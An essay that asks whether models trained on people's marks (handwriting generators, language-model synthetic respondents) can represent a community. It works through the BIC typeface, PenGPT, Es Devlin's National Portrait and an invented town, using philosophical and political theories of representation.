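# Can a machine-learned model represent a community? Identity, aggregation and who may speak for a group

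## How many people's marks become one model

A machine-learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that somebody wrote. The examples are often people's marks, meaning anything a person leaves behind that a machine can record as data, such as handwritten letters, drawings, sung notes, texts or survey answers. An aggregate is a single object computed from many people's marks, and a trained model is one kind of aggregate. When the marks come from members of one group, the model's makers often describe it as representing that group. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "represent" means.

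### The BIC typeface

An early and very public case was the Universal Typeface Experiment, a website that the pen maker BIC opened in June 2014 to collect handwriting from anyone with a touchscreen and merge it into one font. It used no generative model. DDB Worldwide (2014), in *BIC crowdsources the world's handwriting into a single Universal Typeface*, announced it as a celebration of the Cristal ballpoint, of which BIC had made more than 100 billion since 1950. The agency's advertising awards entry (Cannes Lions, 2014) explains the project with the idea that a universal pen ought to have a universal handwriting.

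Shandrow (2014) took part and described the steps in *One World, One Font*. A code linked the contributor's phone to the website on a larger screen. The contributor drew the 26 capitals of the Latin alphabet on the phone, out of order, with a finger or thumb. The site then asked for handedness, age, sex, country and line of work, and played an animation comparing the new letters with the current average. By early July the site held nearly 863,000 characters from 110 countries. When BIC released the font later that year, the design site Dexigner reported a total of more than 1.725 million characters from over 150 countries, which comes to about 66,000 complete alphabets.

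DDB's announcement credits the merging to an "elaborate algorithm" by the production company MediaMonks but does not give its steps. Ben Moss, writing for web designers, described it as combining everyone's strokes and averaging them. A related project, the font Avería, shows more clearly how a letter can be averaged. Its designer averaged existing fonts. According to Creative Bloq's *Averia*, the designer's program placed the same number of points around the outline of every version of a letter, so that each point on one A had a matching point on every other A. It then took the mean position of each set of matching points and drew the new outline through the means. With n versions of the letter, point j of the average is at (p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ + … + pₙⱼ) / n. This method produces a single, fixed shape for each letter.

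BIC's average handwriting looked tidy. Smithsonian magazine's *The Universal Typeface Project Averages the World's Handwriting* called it "sort of boring" and compared it to a grade school writing sample. TIME described it more favorably, as an elegant kind of Comic Sans. In *Universal Typeface Experiment* (2014), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, one contributor noticed that the average Q did not close, and another that the average Y had a form missing from most of the visible samples. Averaging can produce such results. A third contributor had drawn the letter I without crossbars and could not tell afterwards whether this was habit or a copy of the letter on the screen.

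The site also computed averages for subgroups. Left-handers and right-handers had similar averages, as did brokers and artists. Countries differed more, with a narrow B from Saudi Arabia and a wide, curvy one from Romania, but Smithsonian magazine attributed this to the smaller number of samples per country. That seems right, because each person has more effect on the average of a small group, so an apparent national style may only reflect who happened to use the site.

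People's claims for the font varied widely in scope. Joris Pol of MediaMonks spoke of the typeface "that best represents all submissions", a fairly modest claim, though it leaves "best" undefined. Jan Propach of DDB's Düsseldorf office asked what the world's universal handwriting would look like. His colleague Dennis May, quoted by the trade site The Stable, wanted to use something as personal as handwriting "to talk about something more global". The Cannes Lions entry made the broadest claim, the "first crowd sourced cross-section of human handwriting", but explained in the same few paragraphs that the campaign addressed typography-savvy web users first. Shandrow asked where Arabic, Khmer and Japanese were. A commentary in The Conversation that summer called the project essentially a marketing exercise.

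It was an advertisement, so it would be unfair to hold it to a statistician's standard. Still, it extended a claim about "these submissions" to "the world" without any further data. Anyone who trains a model on a group's marks can overgeneralize in the same way.

### From an average to a generative model

A generative model learns to predict how a mark is likely to continue, given its beginning. It does not average its data into a single letter. *PenGPT* (Greydanus, 2026) presents a handwriting model of this kind that is small enough to follow from end to end.

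The builder fits the model to a set of marks called training data. Here the marks were 495,590 words by 1,255 writers, mostly from scanned pages that another program converted into pen strokes. Each word becomes a sequence of steps on a fine grid. At each step the pen moves to one of eight neighbouring cells, touches the page or lifts off it. Compression then merges frequent runs of moves into short strokes, and a typical word needs about 43 of these units.

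The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with about five million adjustable numbers. During training, it receives the text of a word and the strokes so far, and outputs a probability for every possible next stroke. The training procedure then slightly changes the numbers so that the stroke the real writer made would have had a higher probability. This repeats with other strokes and other words for 60,000 rounds.

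The probability of a whole word is the product of the probabilities of its strokes, each given the strokes before it. A network that predicts strokes therefore assigns some probability to every shape anyone might draw, and these probabilities are the distribution the model has learned. Suppose seven in ten people put a bar on top of their J. Averaging the outlines produces a J with a shrunken bar, which nobody wrote. A well-fitted model gives the barred J a probability near 0.7 and the plain J a probability near 0.3, and draws one or the other.

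Processing made the training data narrower than what people wrote. One of Greydanus's sources was a letter that 1,568 people had copied by hand. The copies contained about 245,000 words, of which 76,212 remained after cutting, tracing and checking. The pipeline dropped messy pages and lost long words more often than short ones, so the remaining words tend to be shorter and neater. In the fitting, writers also count in proportion to how many words they supplied. One research collection, with 449 of the 1,255 writers, supplied nearly 70% of the words.

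### Sampling, tuning and prompting

A program generates new handwriting by sampling from such a model. It picks the next stroke at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the trace, computes new probabilities and repeats until the word ends, so two runs give slightly different handwriting. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the program replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to one. This leaves the learned probabilities unchanged at T = 1, and as T approaches 0, the chance of picking the most likely stroke approaches one.

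Greydanus ran a text recogniser over real and generated words. It correctly read 66% of real words that the model had never seen, 54% of words sampled at temperature 1, and 75% of words generated by always taking the likeliest stroke, so the likeliest strokes were more legible to the recogniser than real handwriting. A version of the model with no information about who wrote what reached 87%, and produced everything in "one plain hand". This resembles BIC's alphabet, although nobody had averaged any outlines. Even after training, whoever operates the model can decide whether a group looks varied or uniform by changing the temperature.

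Most of the output is new in the sense that no person made it. Given one to three words of someone's handwriting, PenGPT can continue in the same hand and write a phrase that person never wrote. *DiffInk* (2025) describes a model that blends two writers' styles into handwriting that neither of them produced. But *Dual Orthogonal Guidance for Robust Diffusion-based Handwritten Text Generation* (Nikolaidou, Retsinas and colleagues, 2025) warns that diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from a random starting point, are prone to memorising training samples. A supposedly collective letter could therefore be a more or less intact copy of one contributor's letter.

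Many models are further tuned on human ratings. People compare outputs, and the tuning makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to predict the raters' choices, then uses its scores to tune the original model. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate model and makes each preferred output more probable and each rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before the tuning.

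*Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata, Mibayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests the direct method on four styles: pen, marker, brush, and the work of the calligrapher Etsuzan Tawara. For each style, the model drew 1,333 characters twice, and the first author alone chose between the two versions. The criteria, in order of priority, were a clean background, legible and correct strokes, and faithfulness to the style. Most pairs had no clear winner, which left 30 to 177 usable choices per style. Two students then scored the results out of five. Legibility rose in all four styles. Likeness to the style rose a little for marker and pen, but fell from 4.12 to 3.83 for brush and from 4.31 to 3.87 for Tawara's calligraphy.

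The test used only two raters and 39 characters per style, and according to the paper, the small number of usable choices may also have hurt the Tawara model. But the direction of the result is what one would expect from the order of the criteria. The model first learns only from how people wrote, and tuning then also fits it to how a judge would like them to have written. In an experiment with 422 participants, Mangas Afonso et al. found that people judged letterforms friendlier the more these resembled their own handwriting. A panel of raters could therefore pull a model towards its own handwriting without anyone intending it.

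A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, works the same way as PenGPT but predicts pieces of words instead of strokes. Users steer it with the text they enter. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a person with given attributes, such as a 70-year-old retired nurse who lives in a port town. A model that answers survey questions under such a prompt is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of synthetic respondents is called a silicon sample.

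PenGPT offers a loose analogy, because users can tell it whose handwriting to use. Given three words by a writer it wasn't trained on, it can tell that person's writing from other people's quite well. In a test with 16 candidates, the true writer ranked 1.9 on average, where guessing would give 8.5. But Greydanus also found that the table of writers from training didn't help with new writers, whose style came from their own three words. A persona prompt usually contains a description but no marks by anyone it describes, and the model fills in the rest from whatever accompanied such descriptions in its training data.

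### A town and its hand

Pellbridge is an invented town with 9,000 residents. For the town's anniversary, the library invites everyone to fill in a sheet with the alphabet, one sentence of their own, and their age and district. About 1,400 sheets come back, a third of them from the secondary school, where a teacher set aside a lesson for it. Very few come from the estate by the cannery, where many families first learned to write in another script. The scanning software also rejects many shakily written sheets from the care home.

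A volunteer trains a letter-drawing model on what remains. Three members of the library committee compare pairs of its letters and pick the one they like better, usually the more legible one, and the volunteer tunes the model on their choices. The tuned model turns any text into a clear, slightly rounded script with small variations. Anyone who enters "over 70, harbour district" gets a version with more loops. The council calls the script "our hand" and puts it on street signs and its letterhead.

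A resident who sees one of the signs and asks "does it represent us?" could mean several things, which political theorists also distinguish. The resident may be asking whether the letters are about Pellbridge. They derive from Pellbridge's sheets, but most lettering on street signs isn't about anybody, and it isn't obvious that coming from a place is enough for something to depict it.

Or the resident may be asking about likeness, that is, whether people here write like this, and which people do. Likeness doesn't require any connection to Pellbridge. A model from another town whose schools used the same copybook might match Pellbridge's handwriting just as well.

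Whether the residents accept the script depends much more on what they think of it than on its shape. They could grow fond of a script that resembles nobody's handwriting, or reject one that closely matches their own because the library never approached anyone on the cannery estate.

Then the ferry company announces that it will close the crossing, and the council sends the ministry a protest that a language model drafted from residents' old letters to the newspaper. It goes out in "our hand", signed "the people of Pellbridge". Whether the model may speak for them depends on who agreed to that and whether the residents can take the letter back.

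## What makes a model a representation of anything

Philosophers of science ask what makes a scale ship in a towing tank a model of a full-size ship, or a set of equations a model of a growing population. The resident who asks whether the lettering on the signs is about Pellbridge is asking the same kind of question. Philosophers call the thing represented the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets out the problem as finding the condition that completes the sentence "a model M represents a target T if and only if ...".

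What makes a model represent something is a different question from how good the model is, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Scientific Representation* (2022), Nguyen and Frigg imagine a shipbuilder who has no plans of an ocean liner and uses an empty barrel to stand in for it. The barrel has the wrong shape and is a bad model of the ship, but it is still a model of that ship.

Three tests from this literature are useful for models trained on people's marks. Studying the model should let someone form hypotheses about its target, which philosophers call surrogative reasoning. The model must be able to misrepresent its target, as the barrel does. And an account of representation should make sense of models that turn out to have no target, such as physicists' models of the ether, the substance they once thought carried light.

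A trained model can easily have a missing target. The Pellbridge model accepts any combination of age and district. If someone enters "under 18, care home", it produces a script for a group with no members, and nothing in the letters shows that the group is empty.

### Stipulation

Callender and Cohen give the simplest answer in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* (2006). They think models, like words and pictures, get their ability to represent from people's minds. How a thought can be about something is a hard question, but it belongs to the philosophy of mind. Once we have thoughts, we can make anything stand for anything. A salt shaker represents Madagascar if someone at the dinner table stipulates that it does.

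By this standard, the Pellbridge script represents the town as soon as the council decides that it does. But the council could have decided the same about Times New Roman, without asking 1,400 people to fill in a sheet. The decision also doesn't enable anyone to learn about Pellbridge from the script. Suppose the salt shaker stands to the right of the pepper mill, and a diner concludes that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique. The conclusion is true, but the diner reached it by reading the table as a map, and the stipulation included no rule for doing so. A bare stipulation also can't be wrong about Madagascar, because it doesn't attribute any properties to the island.

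Callender and Cohen reply that some representations are more useful than others, and that usefulness is a practical matter, separate from whether something represents. Their position is consistent, but anyone who accepts it should be unimpressed when a company announces that its model represents a community, because the announcement alone would make the claim true.

In *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2017), Boesch objects that scientists establish a representation together, through a shared practice. Boesch calls this licensing. If the Pellbridge volunteer privately takes the script to stand for the town, people reading the street signs have no part in that. They need some common understanding of what the lettering is for.

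### Resemblance

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that likeness has the wrong logical properties to explain how a portrait represents its sitter, though most people would probably explain it that way. If A is like B, then B is like A, but a photograph of a cracked wing represents the wing without the wing representing the photograph. Everything is also exactly like itself, yet hardly anything represents itself. And any two things are alike in some respect, so unless only certain respects counted, likeness would make everything represent everything.

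A machine-learning engineer could answer that training improves a model's likeness to its data, and that the usual measure of this likeness has a direction. The measure is D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is how often a shape x occurs in the data, q(x) is the model's probability for it, and zero means a perfect match. If 70% of a town's Js have a bar and the model gives the bar a probability of 90%, the mismatch is 0.154 from town to model and 0.116 from model to town. This answers only Goodman's point about symmetry. If likeness were enough for representation, the town would be its own best representation, because its mismatch with itself is zero, and two towns with the same frequencies would represent each other.

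Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to draw anyone, so Putnam concluded that it hasn't made a picture of him. Similarly, the lookalike script from the other town with the same copybook isn't about Pellbridge until somebody uses it to stand for Pellbridge.

Resemblance also explains misrepresentation poorly. If a model must resemble its target in the relevant respects to represent it, a model that doesn't resemble the target fails to represent it at all, rather than misrepresenting it. Ronald Giere tried to repair this by adding a user, who proposes that model and target are similar in certain respects, to a certain degree, for some purpose. If the proposal is false, the model misrepresents the target. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, however, the user alone then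 connects the model to the target. On this account, similarity determines only whether the representation is accurate.

### Inference

Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), starts from what people do with models and sets two conditions for any representation. It must point towards its target (Suárez calls this "representational force"), and it must allow a competent user to draw specific conclusions about that target. Suárez doesn't claim that these conditions are sufficient or try to explain them by anything deeper. According to a review of Suárez's later book, *Inference and Representation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, social use determines where a representation points, so anything can represent anything if the practice allows it.

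Suppose the post office wants to know whether its address-reading machine can read mail from Pellbridge. An engineer generates 10,000 addresses with the library's model, feeds them to the machine and counts the errors. This is surrogative reasoning, and its conclusions can be wrong. Greydanus's tests showed that generated words can be easier or harder for a text recogniser than real ones, depending on the temperature, so the engineer could underestimate or overestimate the errors on real mail. Suárez's account allows for this, because the conclusions that a model supports needn't be true. It also allows for models without targets, since a model can point towards something that doesn't exist.

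Critics complain that the account doesn't explain how users get from the model to their conclusions, a step Gabriele Contessa finds mysterious. The post office's engineer would have the same complaint, because the account includes no method for choosing a temperature or correcting the count afterwards.

### The DEKI account

Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific Representation Is Representation-As*, try to fill that gap with an idea that Goodman and Catherine Elgin developed largely for art. A caricature of Margaret Thatcher in boxing gloves represents her as a boxer, and a scientific model likewise represents its target as being a certain way. They call their account DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation.

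Denotation is the relation between a name and its bearer, and pictures and models can have it too. Henry VIII agreed to marry Anne of Cleves after seeing only Holbein's portrait of her. He found her so unlike it that he had the marriage annulled, but the portrait still denoted her. People can establish denotation by decree, with a caption, or through a causal chain that leads back to the thing denoted.

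A picture can also belong to a kind without denoting anything. A painting of a unicorn is a unicorn-picture, although unicorns don't exist, and a model of a bridge that was never built is still a bridge-model. The script for care-home residents under 18 makes sense in the same way, because it belongs to the kind "handwriting of a group" but denotes no group.

A thing exemplifies a property when it has the property and also refers to it, as a sample does. The paint chip on a manufacturer's card is blue, half an inch long and made in Baltimore, but it is a sample only of the blue. Paint spilled on a carpet is visibly thick, but it isn't a sample of thickness. Which properties a thing exemplifies depends on its context and how it is used. The Pellbridge script is rounded, legible and stored on a library computer, and the council presents it as a sample of the roundness.

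On Frigg and Nguyen's account, a model can have a property under an interpretation without literally having it. The Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of tanks and pipes that economists built to model an economy, holds water and no money, but a fixed rule converts litres into sums of currency. Similarly, a language model that answers survey questions in the name of Pellbridge's residents needn't have any opinion about the ferry. If a rule converts the probability it gives to the answer "keep it" into a share of residents, its probability of 0.6 counts as 60% of them being in favor.

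The key is a rule that converts the model's properties into properties to ascribe to the target. Frigg and Nguyen write it as K(P₁, …, Pₙ) = Q₁, …, Qₘ, where the Ps are the properties the model exemplifies and the Qs are the properties ascribed to the target. On a map at a scale of 1:20,000,000, the key converts 29 centimetres between Paris and New York into 5,800 kilometres. Keys can be much harder to find for other models, such as model ships, because water resistance doesn't change in proportion to a ship's size and engineers can't simply multiply the model's resistance by the scale.

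A generative model needs a key even for something as simple as the bar on a J. Suppose the learned probability of the bar is 0.7, and the operator samples at temperature 0.5. The bar then appears in 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, of the letters. Anyone who knows the temperature T can recover the learned probability from the observed share q as q^T / (q^T + (1 − q)^T), which gives 0.7 again. Someone who has only the letters will overestimate how common the bar was in the training data. The problem is worse for the tuned version of the Pellbridge model, because no simple formula removes the effect of three committee members' taste.

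Imputation is the step in which a user claims that the target has the Qs. A user can skip it even after taking the other steps. In Elgin's example, someone uses a picture of a tree to denote a philosophy department without suggesting that the department is treelike. The council could similarly use "our hand" as an emblem on its letterhead without claiming anything about how anyone writes. If it tells visitors that people here write in a rounded hand, it imputes that style to the residents, and visitors can check whether the claim is true.

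Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that DEKI can't separate justified conclusions from unjustified ones. The council could impute friendliness to the residents because their letters are round, and this would meet all of DEKI's conditions. I think they are right about what DEKI leaves out, but the account is still useful. Under it, anyone who says that a model represents a group must state which group, which features of the model matter, how to translate them, and what the group is supposed to be like, so that people can then argue about the evidence.

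### "It was made from our marks"

People who defend a collective model often skip all this and appeal to where the model came from. They argue that it represents the residents because residents wrote the sheets and the volunteer trained the model on them. This argument also needs the premise that whatever someone computes from a group's marks represents the group.

The premise that a model represents whatever its training data came from is false. If the post office trained its address reader on the same 1,400 sheets, the reader would have the same origin as the script, but it would be a tool for sorting mail, and nobody would use it to describe Pellbridge. PenGPT is a real example, since Greydanus presents it as a model of handwriting, not of the people whose words it learned from. A causal connection to Churchill wouldn't be enough to make the ant's trail a picture of him, even though Putnam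 lists the lack of one among the reasons it isn't. If the ant had been following crumbs that Churchill dropped, its trail still wouldn't be a picture of him.

Origin also doesn't determine which group is the target. The sheets came from Pellbridge, but also from library users, people taught with certain copybooks and residents of a whole region, and a third came from one school. The same causal history leads back to all of these, so something else must make the town the target.

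The best case for origin is a comparison with photographs. A speed camera's picture is of whichever car passed, whatever anyone intended, because the car's shape and position determined the image. A trained model depends on its data in a comparable way, since its numbers would have been different if the residents had written something different. The comparison shows that a causal chain can settle what something denotes, but the model's chain goes back only to the sheets. Most of the 9,000 residents never filled one in, so somebody has to claim that the sheets are a guide to the rest.

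A model also doesn't have to be derived from its target. Phillips and Newlyn's machine began as a model of a Keynesian economy in general, and people at New Zealand's central bank later took it to represent New Zealand's economy. Biologists modelled populations with three sexes before anyone knew of a real one. According to Frigg and Nguyen, those models gained something to denote when social insects with three sexes were discovered. Pellbridge's council could likewise adopt the other town's script as a model of local handwriting, and that model might even be more accurate than the library's.

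A recent account by Kareem Khalifa, Millson and Risjord gives origin a larger role. They hold that a scientific model represents a target only if it yields justified answers to questions about the target, and they consider, among other things, whether measurements of the target supplied the model's values. By that standard, a model with no input from Pellbridge would be hard to defend as a representation of the town. But the measurements needn't be the residents' own marks. A survey of which copybooks the local schools used could supply some of the values. And how well a collection of sheets measures the town depends on how the library collected them.

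The argument from origin probably persuades people because "represents us" can mean either "is about us" or "shows what we are like". The model's origin in the residents' marks gives some support to the claim that it is about them. But it doesn't guarantee that the model shows them correctly, since a bad model can be built from real data.

### A National Portrait

*A National Portrait*, by the British artist and stage designer Es Devlin, ran at London's National Portrait Gallery from 14 May to 27 October 2026. Any adult in the UK could photograph their own face on a Google website, where software turned the photograph into an animated sketch in the style of Devlin's charcoal and chalk drawings. Google's *Es Devlin’s ‘A National Portrait’ for the National Portrait Gallery* (2026) explains that participants could have the sketch redrawn up to five times and then choose whether to add it to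 the display. Each face stayed on the screen for a few seconds before changing into the next, and sitters could withdraw theirs at any time, according to the Associated Press' *How selfies are being turned into an ever-changing digital portrait*.

Creative Bloq's *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits* reports that the model learned from Devlin's own drawings. Google also lists its general Gemini Image model among the components, so the drawings may have been used to adapt a larger system that had already learned from other material. Either way, the visible strokes imitate Devlin's, not the sitters'. The argument from origin therefore gives two answers, neither of which is the nation. The work represents Devlin's hand if we go by the drawings that shaped the model, and the volunteers if we go by the photographs.

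Each sketch denotes the person in the photograph, even when the software gets the face wrong, which Google warns can happen. It is harder to say that thousands of faces together denote a nation. Goodman noted that a double portrait of the Duke and Duchess of Wellington denotes the couple, while part of it denotes the Duke, but that portrait shows everyone it denotes. Devlin spoke of 55 million adults, and even 55,000 sitters would be only one in a thousand of them.

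The nation is the target mainly because of the title. With the same faces and the title *People Who Own Phones*, the work would have a different subject. Goodman's followers would accept this, since captions often establish what a picture denotes, though this caption leaves the target rather vague. AFP's *UK artist seeks selfies for AI-generated 'national portrait'* (2026) describes an appeal to UK residents aged 18 and over. The Associated Press headline refers to "the British people", while Devlin wanted to include everyone in the country "whatever it says in our passport". These are different groups, and the first excludes children, who belong to the nation on most understandings of it. A further question is whether a nation is the kind of group that one picture could be about.

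Devlin's work also gained what Boesch calls licensing from where it was shown. It appeared in a public gallery that exists to show portraits of people who matter to the country, in a room called History Makers, near pictures of the King. Visitors there already know how to take a face on a wall as standing for something national. BIC's typeface also had a grand title, but BIC asked people to accept it through an advertising campaign. Devlin's work, even with the same title, would look more like a product demonstration on a screen in a phone shop.

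The style matters most for what the work attributes to its target. Everyone appears in the same charcoal lines, and each face blends into the next. Devlin told the Associated Press that "we merge from one to the next", and AFP reported that she urged the public to be in the portrait "united". Artdaily's *Interactive portrait of the nation by artist Es Devlin* (2026) quotes a description of the work as a counterpoint to "fractious discourse" about national identity. In DEKI's terms, the display exemplifies continuity between people and imputes it to the nation.

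The portrait passes that test because it can be wrong, since Britain might in fact be badly divided. It does much worse as a source of knowledge. The gallery's director, Victoria Siddall, called it "a true portrait of the nation", but the software would blend the faces in the same way however the sitters felt about one another, and it would have merged photographs of 10,000 Norwegians just as smoothly.

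## Resembling, symbolising and acting for a group

A resident of Pellbridge can accept that the lettering on the street signs is about the town and still say that it doesn't represent the people who live there. The resident is using "represent" in one of its several political senses. Hanna Pitkin separated these in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the starting point for most later discussions. She takes representing to mean making present again, and identifies four views of what that requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the standards for judging a representative under each view. These differ so much that a model could do well by one and badly by another.

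### Four views and their standards

The formalistic view is about procedure. Authorisation is the process by which someone gains the standing to represent others, for example by winning an election. Accountability is the duty to answer to the represented, together with their power to correct or remove the representative. The view includes no standard for doing the job well, so a member of parliament who misses every debate is still a representative if the election was valid and the voters can choose someone else next time.

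Residents could authorise a model in this sense by voting to let it draft the town's letters. Accountability, which can mean explaining one's actions or facing punishment for them, is harder to arrange. A language model can produce an explanation for a letter, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model wrote it. Residents could switch the model off, but the councillors could lose an election over a bad letter, so in practice residents would be holding the councillors to account, not the model.

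Descriptive representation means standing for a group by resembling it, and it is judged by how accurate the resemblance is. This is the kind of representation that trained models are most likely to achieve. The Pellbridge script, however, would have to resemble the whole town's handwriting and not only the sheets that came back, and whether it does is a statistical question. The resemblance would also have to be in features that matter, since having the same average shoe size as the nation would not make a parliament representative.

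In symbolic representation, an emblem stands for a group to the extent that its members accept it. "Our hand" could be such an emblem, as could an anchor or a song. The lettering is a better candidate than the model itself, because hardly anyone will become attached to a file of numbers.

Substantive representation is acting for others, and the standard is whether the representative's actions serve their interests. Pitkin cared most about this view, and described representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". The protest about the ferry might serve the residents' interests, if they want a ferry and the ministry keeps it running. But the representative must also be responsive, because Pitkin thinks of the represented as people with their own judgement, who could object to what someone does in their name. Suppose the ferry company offers a free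 bus and most residents come to accept the closure. A model trained on their old letters will keep defending the ferry until someone finds out what the residents now think and gives it that information.

### A flag and a perfect likeness

Pitkin suggested that some disputes about representation arise because people apply the standard of one view to another. Two more examples from Pellbridge show how much the standards can differ.

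A town's flag has a white heron on it. Most residents couldn't say why the heron is there, but they fly the flag at funerals and football matches. The flag represents them because they accept it, not because it resembles them. If they came to dislike it, it would stop representing them, even if its design stayed the same.

Suppose the library repeats its project and gets a sheet from all 9,000 residents. The volunteer trains a model whose letters match the town's in every measurable frequency. Then the residents see the new script on a sign and hate it. Some find the shaky letters embarrassing. Families on the cannery estate say nobody told them that their handwriting would be displayed in public. A town meeting rejects the script by three to one. The script still resembles the town's handwriting as closely as before, since a vote can't change how people write. But it has failed as an emblem,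 and the volunteer can't fix that by showing that the frequencies match.

Under the symbolic standard, all these rejections count the same, although the residents have different reasons. A neater script might satisfy the people who were embarrassed, but it would not satisfy the families who object to how the library used their sheets. Acceptance is also a crude test, because residents might take to a script because of a clever campaign or a mistaken belief that everyone's handwriting went into it.

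### A claim and its audience

Pitkin mostly takes the represented group as given, with interests that a representative can find out and act on. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that somebody always has to depict the group first, and that any depiction is selective. For Saward, representation begins when a maker claims to an audience that a subject stands for an object. The object is the group as the maker portrays it, and it relates to a referent, the actual group. In Pellbridge, the council is the maker and the script is the subject. The object is a friendly town that writes in one rounded hand. The referent is 9,000 people, some of whom first learned to write in another script.

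The audience can accept the claim, reject it or, as Saward puts it, "read back" the claim by turning it against its maker. In Saward's example of a failed claim, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the British public as deeply concerned about immigration in the 2005 general election, but the vote didn't bear this out.

The scheme suits trained models because the maker of a claim can be different from its subject. Saward imagines someone telling western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of indebted countries. Bono is the subject of that claim, but someone else makes it. Similarly, when a company announces that its model represents a community, the model is the subject and the company is the maker, so the community knows to direct its objections to the company.

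The Bono example also shows that the audience may not include the people the claim is about. Western politicians could accept Bono as a representative without anyone in an indebted country having a say, and the ministry could accept the ferry letter in the same way. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls this audience conferral, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An audience makes someone an informal representative by treating that person's words as the group's, sometimes without the person knowing, but Salkin stresses that this is not authorisation.

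Saward warns that a claim can silence the people it describes, especially when a small elite controls the technology for making claims. But he aims to understand how representation works, and sets aside which claims deserve acceptance. His account can explain how "our hand" might come to represent Pellbridge, but not whether the residents should let it.

A typeface for Rotterdam is a real example of an open claim to represent a city. For *Rotterdam, what's your type?*, the designer Sahra Grete Becker photographed strangers' handwriting around the city, on notes taped to lampposts, beside doorbells and in shop windows. Becker then drew new letters that combined details of the handwriting with the structure of Overpass, a plain typeface in the style of road signs. Becker alone decided which loops and angles to keep, without using a trained model.

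The typeface would be a weak likeness of how Rotterdam writes, because it draws only on people who leave notes in public and on whatever caught Becker's eye. But Becker presents it in an open letter to the city, describing Rotterdam as "soft and harsh, often at the same time" and ending with the question "is this your type, Rotterdam?" That makes it a proposed emblem, so the test is whether people in Rotterdam take it up. The open licence gives them a practical way to respond to the claim, since anyone may alter the letters or add their own. Still, a city has no obvious way to answer a letter. A thousand downloads by designers elsewhere would show that designers like the typeface, but not that Rotterdam accepts it.

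### "It resembles us, so it may speak for us"

The ferry letter goes further than an emblem, because it makes a demand in the residents' name. Someone on the council might defend it like this:

1. The model writes as the residents of Pellbridge write.
2. Whatever resembles a group in this way represents the group.
3. So the model represents the residents.
4. Whatever represents a group may speak for it.
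5. So the model may speak for the residents.

"Represents" changes meaning between lines 3 and 4, so the argument only looks valid. In lines 2 and 3, the word means descriptive representation. Line 4 is plausible only for someone with the standing to act for the group, such as an elected mayor.

The council can't repair the argument by using "represents" in only one sense. If the word means "resembles" throughout, line 4 becomes the claim that whatever resembles a group may speak for it, so a resident who was average in every respect could sign contracts for the town. If it means "has the standing to act for" throughout, line 2 becomes the claim that resemblance is enough to give someone that standing, and the average resident is again a counterexample.

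Any permission for an AI system to speak or vote for people would have to come from something other than the accuracy of its predictions. A more careful defender could avoid the ambiguity of "represent" by arguing that a good enough model will write what the residents would have written, so they lose nothing by letting it write. But this assumes that whoever can predict what people would say may say it for them. Someone married for forty years may know exactly how their spouse will vote, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to cast their spouse's vote.

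### When likeness helps

Likeness can still be a good reason for choosing a representative. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge answers her title's question with a "contingent yes". She also considers contrary evidence from New Hampshire, which in the early 1970s had a higher percentage of women in its legislature than any other US state. The political scientist Irene Diamond found that most of these legislators didn't see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who didn't want a political career.

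Mansbridge identifies four situations in which a disadvantaged group benefits from representatives who resemble its members. Two are about status, and arise when others have long treated the group as unfit to rule or when its members see little legitimacy in the government. In both, having people like them in office does some good whatever those people decide. The other two are about making better decisions, and arise when the group distrusts outsiders or when its interests on some issue are "uncrystallized", meaning that parties and candidates haven't yet taken positions on it.

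Mansbridge illustrates distrust with the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US constitution. A sympathetic senator, Birch Bayh, suggested wording modelled on an existing amendment. The campaigners distrusted him, and one of his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical". They rejected the wording as too weak. Mansbridge thinks they might have accepted it from a female senator, and that it could have saved the amendment, which the states never ratified. Nobody can test that guess, but it shows how likeness could affect an outcome even when two senators support the same policy.

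A 1993 Senate vote is the example for uncrystallized interests. Senator Jesse Helms had attached an unrelated amendment to a bill. The amendment renewed the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes. She had almost certainly never mentioned the issue in her campaign, and without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed. The case also complicates the test for symbols, because the Daughters accepted the flag as their emblem but Moseley-Braun found it offensive, and the Senate's approval would have implicated her too.

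It is doubtful how much of this carries over to a model. The likeness that matters to Mansbridge is shared experience, and skin colour, accent and church ties help voters because they are signs of it. A model can reproduce these signs without having had the experience. Mansbridge calls this "pseudo-description" when politicians do it, and gives the example of President Gerald Ford, who tried to impress Mexican American voters in Texas by eating a tamale but did it badly. A model that writes about the ferry in the local idiom would be doing much the same thing, though with more skill.

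A model that checked every amendment might well have picked out the Confederate flag, because people have written so much about it. Issues on which there is no record yet of the group's views are harder. A model can extrapolate to them, but its makers have nothing to check the result against, and these are the cases where Mansbridge thinks shared experience is worth most. A model also seems unlikely to overcome distrust. If the families on the cannery estate don't trust the council, they have little reason to trust a program that the council runs.

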